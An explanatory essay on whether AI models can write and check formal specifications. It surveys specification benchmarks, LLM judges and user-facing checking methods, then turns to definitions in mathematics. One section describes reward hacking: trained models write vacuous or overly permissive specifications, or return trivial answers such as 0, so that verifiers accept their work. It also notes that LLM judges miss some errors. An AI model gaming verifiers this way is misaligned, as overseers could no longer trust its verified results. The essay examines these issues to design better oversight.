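Most conjectures have no such following. Tsoukalas and colleagues also used Gemini, Google's language model, to translate 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences into Lean. As a safeguard, AlphaProof Nexus had to prove test lemmas showing that each formal definition gave the correct first few terms of the sequence. It then proved 44 of the conjectures, and a manual review found that all 44 had been formalized correctly.

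General-purpose models have since resolved more of the same 492 statements. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them on a budget of $50 per attempt. When Adamczewski rechecked the proofs with Comparator, the number fell to 144, mainly because five of the Lean statements had an unusual defect. He did not further check what the statements mean, and at least 100 of the 144 were not among the 44 that people had reviewed. He expects that some of the 492 are misformalized and that these are probably easier to resolve, so they may be over-represented among the successes. He argues that this hardly affects comparisons between models, since faulty statements are unlikely to favour one model strongly over another. But anyone who wants to know whether a particular conjecture is true still has to compare its Lean statement with the encyclopedia.

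## Can AI systems write the specification themselves?

When Gemini translated conjectures about integer sequences into Lean, reviewers found no mistakes in the 44 that AlphaProof Nexus went on to prove. Results for software are more mixed. In May 2026, the best model that Agarwal and colleagues tested wrote a specification that passed every available test for 77.8% of short programming tasks. Two other leading models scored 57.8% and 51.1%. Researchers have checked models' specifications against experts' specifications, proofs and tests, and the results depend heavily on which they use.

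### Comparing it with an expert's version

An obvious check is whether the model's specification means the same as an expert's. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write Lean specifications for 350 tasks, 161 from CLEVER and 189 from VERINA, a similar collection whose tasks also have examples of right and wrong outputs. They ran the model in four setups with different prompts and ways of repairing failed attempts.

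On the VERINA tasks, Lean accepted between 85% and 96% of the attempts as well-formed statements, depending on the setup. This check covers only form, so it would pass a specification for addition that requires the answer to be 7. A much stricter check looks for proofs that the model's specification and the expert's imply each other. An automatic search found both proofs for at most 2% of the VERINA tasks and for none of the CLEVER tasks. The search can miss proofs, so the true share of equivalent specifications could be higher.

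The expert's version can also be wrong. CLEVER's specification for the area of a triangle starts with the case where the base is 0, and missing brackets make the rest of the formula apply only in that case. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, it accepts an area of 999, while GPT-5.6 Sol's version requires the correct area of 3.

Nair and colleagues point out that fault but overlook one in CLEVER's specification for adding x and y. They treat it as equivalent to the model's version, which requires the output to equal x + y. As they print it, CLEVER's version requires only that there be some number r for which "if the program outputs r, then r − x − y = 0". A program that answers 5 to 2 + 2 meets this requirement because r can be 6. The program doesn't output 6, so the "if" part is false and the whole statement counts as true. Every program passes this way, because there is always some number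 it doesn't output. Replacing "if … then" with "and" would fix the specification.

In both examples the model was right and the answer key was wrong. This fits the audit by Sosso and colleagues, which found arguable errors in half of CLEVER's specifications. Other collections have similar problems. Reviewers had already found fault with 10% of the specifications in an expert-written set of 50 Dafny programs. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) reports nine more programs in that set with an ambiguous specification or an error in the code.

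Nair and colleagues also ran VERINA's examples against the model's specifications. Of 756 attempts, 185 passed and 469 did not, but in 357 of those 469 the testing software had failed. The study therefore doesn't show how often GPT-5.6 Sol gets a specification right. It also gives an example of a misleading test result. For the task "return any whole number greater than x", the researchers wrote a specification with the right postcondition but a precondition that no input meets. This made the specification vacuous, yet it got a perfect score on the sample outputs.

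### Proving one example at a time

In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested specifications on sample inputs and outputs instead of using equivalence proofs. Six models wrote specifications for HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python tasks, in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. A specification passed only if a model could prove that it accepted every sample input-output pair and could not prove that it accepted any of ten wrong outputs.

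Newer models scored much higher. OpenAI's GPT-4o passed on 4% of the specifications, GPT-5 on 15%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 28%. Much of the improvement was in syntax. Only 15% of GPT-4o's specifications were valid Rocq, compared with 78% of Gemini's.

Gemini did only slightly better with specifications written by human experts than with its own. It could prove all the sample cases for 50 of the 164 (30%) using the experts' specifications, which took several person-weeks to write and review, and for 46 (28%) using its own. The low scores therefore seem to reflect weak proving more than weak specifications. Yang and colleagues use the term "evaluation duality" for the problem that when a proof fails, the fault may lie with either the specification or the prover.

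Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, found the same ambiguity when they checked programs against VERINA's own specifications. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each wrote a program for every task, then had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and up to 50 to prove it wrong. For 60% of tasks with Claude and 53% with GPT-5.1, the program passed its tests but the model could not prove it correct or wrong.

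Proving has since become much less of an obstacle, at least in languages that automate more of the work. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, working from specifications that came from people, wrote both a program and a complete proof for 97.6% of the tasks held out from DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs.

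### Running the specification

Agarwal and colleagues turned each specification into a program and ran it. A verifier normally analyzes a specification without running it, so they extended the feature of Verus (a verifier for the programming language Rust) that converts specifications into ordinary Rust code. The code takes an input, or an input and an output, and returns "accept" or "reject".

The benchmark, Verus-SpecBench, has 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The site's official tests provide valid inputs and correct answers. Invalid inputs and wrong answers come from "hacks", in which a contestant tries to break a rival's program with an awkward input. The precondition should reject any input that the site rejects as invalid. If the input is valid and makes the rival's program give a wrong answer, the postcondition should reject that answer. Each problem has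 about 230 test cases on average. The model saw only three of them, all examples the specification should accept, and it had $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem.

| Model | Accepted everything it should | Also rejected everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
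| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

The three lowest-scoring models have open weights, and many of their specifications failed to compile. By contrast, nearly half of GPT-5.3-Codex's failures were specifications that accepted everything they should but also accepted something wrong. Its score would have been 19 points higher without the hacks.

Agarwal and colleagues describe three recurring kinds of failure:

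- The precondition leaves out a promise about the input. In one problem, all but at most one of the given rectangles share a point. Gemini and GPT-5.3-Codex both omitted this, and without it nobody could prove a correct program correct.
- The postcondition accepts wrong answers. Another problem gives a list of sticks and requires the four that form a rectangle with the smallest possible P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S the area. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a formula for comparing two rectangles but never used it. Its specification accepted a 9-by-15 rectangle, which scores about 17.1, when the list also allowed a 1-by-1 square, which scores 16.
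- The postcondition rejects right answers. Gemini did this with a complicated description of overlapping intervals, in a problem that Claude specified correctly in a simpler way.

Models often fail to specify problems that they can solve. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems that GPT-5.3-Codex had specified wrongly and that have only one right answer for each input. The same model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them, or 82%. One likely reason is that a specification must define what counts as valid input, whereas a contest program can assume its input is valid. The model has probably also seen far more Python than Verus.

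GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 56% and 58% on each of three complete runs, but the problems it got right varied from run to run. It was right at least once on 76% of the problems and right all three times on only 35%. Trying several times therefore helps a lot if someone can tell which attempt is right.

### Who checks the specification?

A person can review a specification that a model wrote, but that brings back some of the work the model was supposed to save. Having another model review it, or the same one again, takes less human effort. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications for 527 problems after reading the problem text and a few test cases. Execution had shown that 191 of the specifications were wrong, and the model accepted 49 of those, or 26%. It also rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed every test.

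The judge was still useful, because 36% of all the specifications were wrong, compared with about 14% of those it approved. But Bob, the student who wanted to stop trusting his model, would have a roughly one-in-seven chance that the specification used in his proof was wrong.

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, studied such judges on a larger scale. They collected 3,234 pairs, each with an English requirement and a formal version in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle or Rocq. Some formal versions matched the requirement and others didn't, usually because someone had deliberately altered one of the two. A third of the pairs contained harmless rewrites, so that a judge couldn't succeed just by noticing edits. All 182 mismatched Dafny examples still passed verification.

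When Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw a requirement and its formal specification together, it correctly judged whether they matched about 80% to 84% of the time, averaging its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful pairs. It accepted some unfaithful specifications and rejected some faithful ones, including one in five of those written in Dafny. Amster and colleagues suspected that the requirement biases the reader, because someone who has just read "sort a list" expects the formula to describe sorting. Their tool therefore has one model translate the specification into English without seeing the requirement, and the judge then compares that translation with the requirement. In one example, the requirement was to remove the front element of a list, but the translation described removing the last one.

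This raised the average to between 88% and 93%, mostly by accepting more of the faithful specifications. Amster and colleagues also gave the single judge the tool's list of harmless rewrites and common errors. On Lean, that judge missed 4% of the unfaithful statements, while the tool missed 12%. Accepting more faithful specifications but missing more unfaithful ones is a bad trade for oversight, because a missed error can stay hidden. When the judge also saw the formal text, translation gave the strongest judge almost no benefit.

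Many of the unfaithful theorem statements in this collection are negations of the originals. A model's own mistakes are usually subtler, so these scores may be too high.

### Why permissive specifications pay

Honest mistakes can make a specification too strict or too weak, but training can push a model toward weak ones. Suppose a model writes both a specification and a program, and earns a reward whenever the verifier accepts the program. If the model loosens the postcondition to allow more outputs, every program that passed before still passes, and some wrong programs may now pass too. Narrowing the precondition has the same effect.

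In the extreme case, the postcondition is always true or the specification is vacuous, and any program earns the reward. This can happen without the model intending to deceive, because permissive specifications earn rewards more often and training therefore makes them more common.

Researchers who train models to write specifications already guard against empty ones. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for specifications such as "ensures true" or "requires false". Otherwise, an empty specification that verifies could score higher than a meaningful one that fails, and the model might learn to write empty ones. This rule blocks the crudest cases, but it may miss a weak condition such as "the answer is not negative", which isn't literally empty.

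For a master's thesis at MIT, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small model to write Dafny programs for specifications that it had no part in writing. The model's average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the answers Tan examined exploited weak specifications. In a task called "Cowbell Packing", the specification required only that the answer be at least 0, so the model returned 0.

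In another task, the specification contained a formula for the area of a farm, and the model's program just called that formula. Tan counts this as exploitation too, because the model didn't have to work anything out. But the program is correct, so a customer would have no reason to complain. Tan logged answers for only five validation tasks, so the thesis doesn't show how much of the 58.1% came from tricks of either kind.

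Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger collection and kept 1,149 whose specifications seemed faithful and not too easy. The same style of training on these tasks never raised the average reward above 24.7%. Harder tasks explain some of that drop. Some weak specifications probably remained, since a language model had judged them.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures the damage more directly. In its experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model trained against verifiers that were deliberately too permissive, while an exact verifier recorded the true score of every answer. The model's true score was lower than with training on the exact verifier in every repeat of the main experiment, and the difference was statistically significant in most repeats.

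Ma and colleagues designed a reward that gives a model nothing to gain by cheating when the specification comes from someone else. After each submission, an audit extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original. Any change fails the audit, even if the verifier accepts the program. A verified program with an intact specification scores between 2 and 3 points, and an honest but incomplete proof scores between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only because the model altered the specification gets at most 0. If the model made the verifier assume what should have been proved, the program gets −2 or less. After training with this reward, a 35-billion-parameter model verified 93.5% of held-out DafnyBench tasks, up from 66.1%.

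The audit needs an original to compare the specification against. If the model writes the specification itself, no original exists, and the developers would have to rely on tests or a judge instead. Rewarding the model for convincing a judge would then give it an incentive to find the kinds of error that the judge overlooks.

### The case for optimism

One answer is to have different models write the specification and the program. Developers could reward the first model for accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones, rather than for programs that pass, and freeze its specification before the second model starts. This would remove most of the reward for writing a permissive specification, although honest mistakes would remain.

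Those mistakes are also becoming rarer. Newer models did far better in Yang and colleagues' comparison, and the models in Agarwal and colleagues' table already have successors. For at least 86% of the problems in Verus-SpecBench, some model wrote a specification that passed every test. Most of these tasks are therefore within reach of current methods, and much of the remaining problem is that models don't succeed consistently.

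Engineers also need to write a specification only once. They can rewrite a sorting program many times and prove each version against the same specification, so it is worth spending days checking it. This argument is strong for sorting, encryption and other functions that many programs share. It is weaker for an AI system that does something new every hour, because each new task needs its own specification, which also has to be checked.

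### What contest problems leave out

Contest problems are unusually easy to specify. Problem setters state the size of every input, define what counts as a right answer, and add worked examples, because thousands of contestants will complain about anything unclear. Verus-SpecBench therefore mainly tests whether a model can translate clear problem statements into formal specifications. It can't show whether a model would notice that "daily average" has two meanings, or that a customer forgot to say what should happen when a machine fails.

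The problems are also short, and each fits in one file. Ma and colleagues report that the median specification is 16 lines long in DafnyBench and 117 lines long in SWE-Proof, a collection based on repairs to real Python projects. Specifications in SWE-Proof also often cover several functions that depend on one another.

Above all, contest problems come with tests that can be used to check a specification. Agarwal and colleagues kept only problems with at least five test cases of each kind, which was possible because contestants had spent years writing "hacks", inputs meant to break each other's programs. Passing these tests still doesn't prove that a specification is faithful. Amrollahi and colleagues calculate that a program error affecting one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 random tests. Hacks do better than random inputs because people choose them to expose errors.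 But a company that orders a new kind of program has no hacks and often few tests, so it can't tell whether the specification it gets from a model is among the 78% that would have passed or the 22% that would have failed.

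## How can a person check a specification without an answer key?

A company without official tests or an expert's specification can still ask the person who wants the program. Lahiri argues that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is something that always gives the right verdict. But many users can't read a formal specification, and even experts can miss a one-way arrow. So researchers have looked for questions that users can answer more easily than "Is this formula right?"

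Lahiri calls the wider task intent formalization, or translating an informal request into requirements that a computer can check. These requirements can be partial. A few example tests specify part of what the user wants, and general conditions on the output specify more. In one collection of real bugs from large Java projects, conditions written by language models caught about one bug in eight. But oversight by proof needs something close to a complete specification, because a dishonest prover could exploit whatever the conditions leave open.

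### Altering the right answer

A user who can't read a specification can often say what the program should return for a particular input. Lahiri used such examples to score specifications. A verifier first checks that the specification accepts the correct output. A script then alters that output in up to five ways, and the score is the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects.

GPT-4's specification for shared elements, with its one-way arrow, shows how this works. For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the right output is 4, 5. Lahiri's script alters a list by dropping a number or inserting a random one, which might give these five outputs:

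| Altered output | Every number in both arrays? | No repeats? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| 4, 5, 9 | No | Yes | Rejected |
| 1, 4, 5 | No | Yes | Rejected |
| 4, 4, 5 | Yes | No | Rejected |

The specification rejects three of the five, so it scores 0.6, the same score Lahiri reports. The repaired specification, with the two-way arrow, rejects all five and scores 1. The user can also see from the first row that an answer of 4 alone is wrong, without knowing what the arrow means.

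Lahiri applied the method to 64 Dafny specifications. With a few exceptions, those that reviewers had labelled "strong" scored above 0.66 and those labelled "weak" scored below it. But a good specification can score below 1. If the script had swapped the two numbers to give 5, 4, for example, a good specification would have accepted that output too, because the order doesn't matter. Faulty specifications can also get a perfect score, since the script tries only a few alterations and they may not resemble the mistakes that programmers or models make.

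Proving each verdict can be slow, so in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) search for wrongly accepted outputs by trying random ones. One of their tasks is to decide whether a list is a rotated sorted list, such as 3, 4, 1, 2. A draft specification required only that the list have this property if the program answers "true". The right answer for the list 1, 2, 3 is "true", but the search found that the specification also accepted "false", so a program that always answers "false" would have passed.

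The same draft had a second fault. Its precondition allowed only lists with at least two numbers, although the task has no such limit. The list 1, 2, 3 meets that precondition, so the check on the input passed and didn't reveal the fault. To expose it, someone would have had to think of a list with one number or none.

Random testing missed many faults in the CLEVER collection. Sosso and colleagues audited the collection and found 80 of its 161 specifications arguably wrong. They note that Feng and colleagues' testing flagged 18, including 16 for being too permissive. The audit applied a broader standard of error, which may explain part of the difference.

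For a short function, the user probably needs only a few minutes to confirm some examples. That confirmation is essential if a model wrote the examples. A model that interprets "remove duplicates" as "keep one copy of each number" will write both the specification and the expected output to match that interpretation, so the two will agree even if the user meant something else.

### Asking where the candidates disagree

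Many examples tell the user nothing about which reading a model has chosen. Every sensible program for shared elements returns 2, 3 for the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, proposed a system called TiCoder that looks for more informative examples. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes many candidate programs for the request, along with many candidate tests. Each test gives an input and an expected output.
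2. TiCoder runs every program on every test and picks the test that splits the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail.
3. The user says whether the expected output is right.
4. TiCoder discards the programs that contradict the user's answer, then picks another test.

If the task is to find the elements two lists share, a tool might ask the user whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who says no has decided that the result shouldn't contain repeats, perhaps without having thought about it before. If each question split the remaining candidate programs in half, seven questions would reduce 100 candidates to one.

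*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 15 programmers. Lahiri later described them as professional developers, but nine of the 15 came from academia. Each programmer did three tasks, each with a different assistant. In each task, the programmer had to find the one correct program among five. GPT-3.5 had introduced bugs into the other four. The first assistant only showed the five programs. The second asked two yes-or-no questions and removed the programs that contradicted the answers. The third gave two inputs and had the programmer supply the outputs.

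| Assistant | Correct evaluations | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 40% | 328 seconds |
| Yes-or-no questions | 84% | 284 seconds |
| Programmer supplies the output | 64% | 254 seconds |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time were not. Programmers also reported much less mental effort with either kind of question. Some of the improvement came from having fewer programs to choose from, since correct answers to the questions left three or four of the five. This raises the chance of a lucky guess from 20% to between 25% and 33%, which is far too little to explain the whole effect. But the study was small, and its tasks were short functions with clear descriptions.

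One task shows why supplying an output is riskier than judging one. The program had to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that was missing from a sorted list. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, every programmer who saw the assistant propose the correct answer, 0, agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that some programmers might also have agreed with 3 if the assistant had proposed it.

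A wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program. Zhang and colleagues describe the general problem that each extra check helps catch false claims but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. Someone who answers each question correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, will get five in a row right only about 77% of the time. Fakhoury and colleagues also simulated a user who never errs. On a standard set of Python tasks, the program that a version of GPT-4 ranked first was correct 67% of the time without questions, 82% after one yes-or-no question and 84% after five. Most of the benefit came from the first question, so a careful user could reasonably stop early.

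TiCoder chooses between programs, but the same approach could choose between specifications by looking for an output that one accepts and another rejects. It could also help with preconditions, because TiCoder lets users answer that an input is invalid. In one task, the top-ranked question was about an empty list, on which 61 of 80 candidate programs crashed. Answering "invalid" didn't eliminate any program, but someone writing a specification would have learned that the precondition must exclude empty lists.

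TiCoder can't find a misreading that all the candidate programs share. If every program keeps one copy of each duplicate, no test of that behavior will distinguish them, so nothing prompts TiCoder to check it with the user.

### Comparing independent versions

Several people or models can each write a specification for the same request, and a prover can try to show that the specifications are equivalent. If they differ, it may find an output that only one accepts. For the two specifications for shared elements, the prover could show that the original accepts everything the repaired version accepts. It could not prove the reverse, because the original accepts the output 4 and the repaired version rejects it.

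In Sosso and colleagues' audit of CLEVER, AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 wrote their own specifications without seeing the human-written ones, then tried to prove the two equivalent. When an agent couldn't, it had to explain whether one version was wrong or both were reasonable. The audit's list of 81 faulty tasks came only from Claude's runs. The other two models together blamed the human-written version on 77 of those tasks.

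Comparing specifications revealed many more errors than writing programs to meet them did. Claude wrote a program and a valid proof for 34 of the 81 faulty tasks, because a program can meet a wrong specification.

The comparison also exposed the 13 ambiguous requests. Defensible readings most often differed on inputs at the edge of what the task allows, such as an empty list. The person who wants the program can say what should happen with these inputs, but a prover can't decide this. Asking Claude to write out all the reasonable readings didn't help much. It produced 290 specifications for 105 tasks, and only 15 of them were provably equivalent to the human-written version.

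Equivalence proofs can also mislead. In one task, GPT-5.4's first specification contained the same error as the human-written one, so the two were provably equivalent. The error became apparent only when the model tried again with test cases. In another task, both versions relied on the same faulty helper function. A third kind of false agreement came from CLEVER's definition of equivalence, which requires that the same programs satisfy both specifications. If each specification is impossible to meet for at least one input, no program satisfies either, so the two count as equivalent regardless of what they require for other inputs. Sosso and colleagues recommend comparing the specifications input by input instead.

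Changing the definition doesn't help with shared misreadings. Two authors who read the same ambiguous sentence are likely to choose the more common interpretation, and models trained on similar text are probably even more likely to agree. Their agreement is good evidence against individual slips, such as a missing bracket, but much weaker evidence that they understood what the user meant.

Models can do most of the writing and proving, so people are needed mainly where versions differ. That can still be a lot of work. The CLEVER team had to review a written argument for every specification that the audit called faulty.

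### Proving what should follow

A user who can't judge a whole specification may be able to judge its consequences. Contributors to Formal Conjectures use test lemmas for this purpose, and *IronSpec* presents a similar method for software. One of its examples is a specification for sorting that requires only that each number in the output be no larger than the next. For the input 42, 1, 500, the specification should reject the output 42, 500, which is missing the 1, but a verifier can't prove that it rejects this output. *IronSpec* recommends then trying to prove that the specification accepts the output. That proof succeeds, which confirms the fault.

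A consequence can also cover every input. For instance, the output of a sorting program should always have as many numbers as the input. This sentence is much easier to read than a formal specification, but a list of such sentences can still leave gaps. If the input is 3, 2, 1, the output 1, 1, 1 is in order and has the right length. To rule it out, somebody has to think to add that the output must contain the same numbers as the input.

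Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 small proofs for simple specifications in which they had planted errors, and the proofs exposed every error. The verifier needed extra lines for only 21 of the proofs, on average fewer than two each. The researchers also used the method to confirm ten faults in the specifications of six real verified systems. Two were in an encryption library from Amazon's cloud division. The library's code appeared to be correct, but its specification would also have accepted a program that returned a single zero byte for every message.

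The most complicated case was QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are dishonest. Its specification described what a dishonest computer can do. Goldweber and colleagues expected that such a computer could copy signatures from any message it received, but found that the specification allowed this only for some kinds of message. When they removed the restriction, the proof that the protocol was safe no longer worked. A second fault let a dishonest computer use honest computers' signatures that it had never received. The restriction had hidden the effects of this fault, so the original proof had succeeded despite both faults.

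Goldweber and colleagues also look for consequences worth checking by making small changes to the specification and seeing whether the existing program still meets the changed version. If the program meets a stricter version, it does more than the original requires, and a person should ask whether the extra requirement belongs in the specification. These checks produced 61 hints, 13 of which they judged to be false alarms. One hint revealed a fault in a file server's specification, which would have accepted a program that answers every request of certain kinds with an error. The technique can miss a fault when the program and the specification share it.

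This method takes more expert time than the others. Goldweber and colleagues needed one to two hours for the file server, including learning how the system worked. Writing a full set of small proofs took anywhere from a few hours to, for the largest systems, several days. That is little time for software that took years to verify, but a lot for an AI system that needs a new specification for every task.

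### Translating it back

A user can also have a model translate the specification into ordinary language and compare the translation with the original request. This takes a minute or two of reading, requires no knowledge of logic, and can expose a serious misunderstanding. For example, a user who wanted to remove every number that appears more than once would notice the mistake if the translation read "keep one copy of each number".

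The translation can also hide the error. A literal translation of the faulty specification for shared elements would be "every number in the result is in both arrays, and no number appears twice", while a smoother one would be "the result lists the numbers that the arrays share, without repeats". The second describes what the user wanted, but not what the specification requires. A model trained on many such tasks may still produce it, translating the specification as if it were correct. Even a model that isn't given the original request, as in the tool that Amster and colleagues tested, may infer it from the formula.

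Even a literal translation can mislead. Karazoupis's faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture, translated word for word, sounds correct to anyone who doesn't know how Lean subtracts. Testing it with the primes 3 and 3 and a target of 20 would expose the error.

Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking study by Si and colleagues (2024), in which explanations from a language model made people faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers. Translating a specification into prose carries a similar risk, because a clear paragraph gives the reader little reason to look at the formula behind it. The translation is therefore safer when it comes with a few concrete inputs and outputs that a program has checked against the specification.

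### Recognising the right answer

All five methods depend on somebody recognising whether a result is right, usually in a concrete case, so they may not work when no person can judge the result. Fakhoury and colleagues give the example of asking whether a number is the 100th prime. Most users couldn't answer quickly, but they could look up or compute the answer, 541. For the QBFT protocol, only someone who understood its security assumptions could say whether a dishonest computer should be able to copy a particular signature.

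Experts can also understand a case and still disagree about what the specification should accept. Fonseca and colleagues, for example, disagreed with IronFleet's developers over repeated requests.

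## Can a proof checker tell a good definition from a bad one?

Mathematicians who define a term must decide what it should cover, and they can disagree about this, as people did about IronFleet's specification. A formal statement about polyhedra or secure encryption is faithful only if its definitions of "polyhedron" and "secure" are faithful too.

A good definition is well formed, faithful and fruitful. It is well formed if every symbol has a meaning and the parts fit together, faithful if it covers exactly what people had in mind, and fruitful if it helps people state, prove or understand something they care about. A proof checker settles whether a definition is well formed. It can also confirm consequences of the definition, but a person has to decide whether those consequences make it faithful or fruitful.

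### Theorems about almost nothing

Suppose someone calls a function f on the real numbers "gentle" if, for all x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (x − y)².

Lean would accept this definition. It would also accept proofs that every gentle function is continuous and that the average of two gentle functions is gentle, and a researcher could fill a paper with such theorems. But the only gentle functions are constants. If you go from 0 to 1 in 1,000 equal steps, f changes by at most a millionth at each step, so by at most a thousandth in total. With a million steps, the total is at most a millionth. More steps make this bound as small as you like, so f(0) and f(1) must be equal, and the same argument works for any two points.

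Lean could check this proof too, and most people who saw it would drop the definition, but somebody has to think of looking for it. Software can sometimes do this unprompted. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes FERMAT, a system that invents definitions and has a rule for conjecturing that a definition has no examples. A separate prover then tries to prove or disprove the conjecture.

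An empty definition isn't always a bad one, though. "A counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem" has no examples, and that is what Wiles proved.

### Judging a definition by what follows from it

Mathlib builds each real number out of infinite sequences of fractions, but few people who use real numbers think of them that way. Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who led a large project to formalize a theorem of Peter Scholze's in Lean, argue that we can test a formal definition by seeing what we can prove from it, without studying how it is built.

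For the real numbers, this test is decisive. Apart from differences in labelling, there is only one system of numbers with the usual arithmetic and ordering in which every non-empty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound. The fractions don't qualify, because the fractions whose square is below 2 have no least upper bound among the fractions. Once Lean has confirmed that Mathlib's real numbers have all these properties, it doesn't matter how Mathlib constructs them.

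Few definitions have such a complete description. For the rest, people can prove only some of the facts they expect to hold, as contributors to Formal Conjectures do with their test lemmas. Both methods also require people to already know what the term should mean, and they often don't when a concept is new.

### What is a polyhedron?

In 1758 Leonhard Euler conjectured a rule about polyhedra, solids with flat faces such as cubes and pyramids. If V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, then V − E + F = 2. In *Proofs and Refutations*, a philosophical dialogue set in a classroom, Imre Lakatos retells how mathematicians kept finding solids that break the rule.

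| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Two tetrahedra that share an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Cube with a smaller cube standing on its top face | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |
| Picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |

*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) credits the picture frame to Simon L'Huilier. The frame has four bars, each with four sloping faces. At each corner of the frame, two bars meet in a square with four corners and four edges. This gives 16 corners, 16 edges where bars meet, 16 edges along the bars, and 16 faces.

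Some defenders of the formula responded by changing the definition of a polyhedron. If a polyhedron must be a single connected surface, the hollow cube doesn't count, because it has separate outer and inner surfaces. If exactly two faces must meet at every edge, the joined tetrahedra don't count, because four faces meet at their shared edge. Lakatos calls this tactic monster-barring. One of his characters mocks it by proposing to define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. That definition is well formed, and Lean would accept a very short proof that all such polyhedra obey Euler's formula.

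A more useful way to revise the definition is to find out where a proof of the formula breaks down. Augustin-Louis Cauchy published this one in 1813:

1. Remove one face and stretch the rest flat, as if it were made of rubber. This lowers F by 1, so the flat network should give V − E + F = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
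3. Remove triangles from the outside, one at a time. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a corner and a face, so the total still stays the same.
4. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The picture frame fails at step 1 because flattening it would tear it or fold it over. The cube with a smaller cube on top fails at step 2 because the larger cube's upper face is a ring around the smaller cube, and the first line across a ring adds an edge without dividing the face in two. If the definition requires that a polyhedron can be flattened after removing a face and has no ring-shaped faces, Cauchy's argument does prove the formula for every polyhedron.

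The two faults can also cancel each other out. A picture frame with a flat front and back has 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces, two of them ring-shaped, so V − E + F is 2 despite the hole.

Mathematicians could also keep the original picture frame as a polyhedron and change the formula. To see how, count the independent loops that one can trace along the edges. Connecting V corners without making a loop takes V − 1 edges, and every further edge adds one loop, so there are E − V + 1. Some of these loops are just the outlines of faces. The outlines of all but one face are independent, and the last follows from the others, so they account for F − 1 loops. The number left over is

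(E − V + 1) − (F − 1) = 2 − (V − E + F).

For the cube, this is 5 − 5 = 0. For the picture frame, it is 17 − 15 = 2, with one loop running around the opening and the other around a bar. On surfaces of this kind, each hole adds two such loops, so the general formula is V − E + F = 2 − 2g, where g is the number of holes.

Lean would accept correct proofs of Euler's formula for polyhedra without dents, Cauchy's version for polyhedra that can be flattened, and the general formula. None of these proofs makes its definition of "polyhedron" the right one. Mathematicians value the general formula most because it explains the exceptions, and because counting leftover loops grew into homology, a way of studying shapes in any number of dimensions. Aggarwal and colleagues date Henri Poincaré's proof of the general formula to 1895, 137 years after Euler's conjecture.

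### What is secure encryption?

In the early 1980s Goldwasser and Micali, who later helped invent interactive proofs, proposed an exact definition of secure encryption. They called it semantic security. It requires that whatever an eavesdropper can efficiently work out about a message from its encrypted form, she could have worked out almost as well without it. An equivalent version is a game:

1. The attacker receives the public key, which lets anyone encrypt messages, and picks two messages of the same length.
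2. A referee tosses a coin, encrypts one of the two messages, and shows the attacker the result.
3. The attacker guesses which message it was.

An encryption method is secure in this sense if no efficient attacker can win noticeably more than half the time. This definition rules out any method that always encrypts the same message in the same way, because the attacker could encrypt both messages herself and compare.

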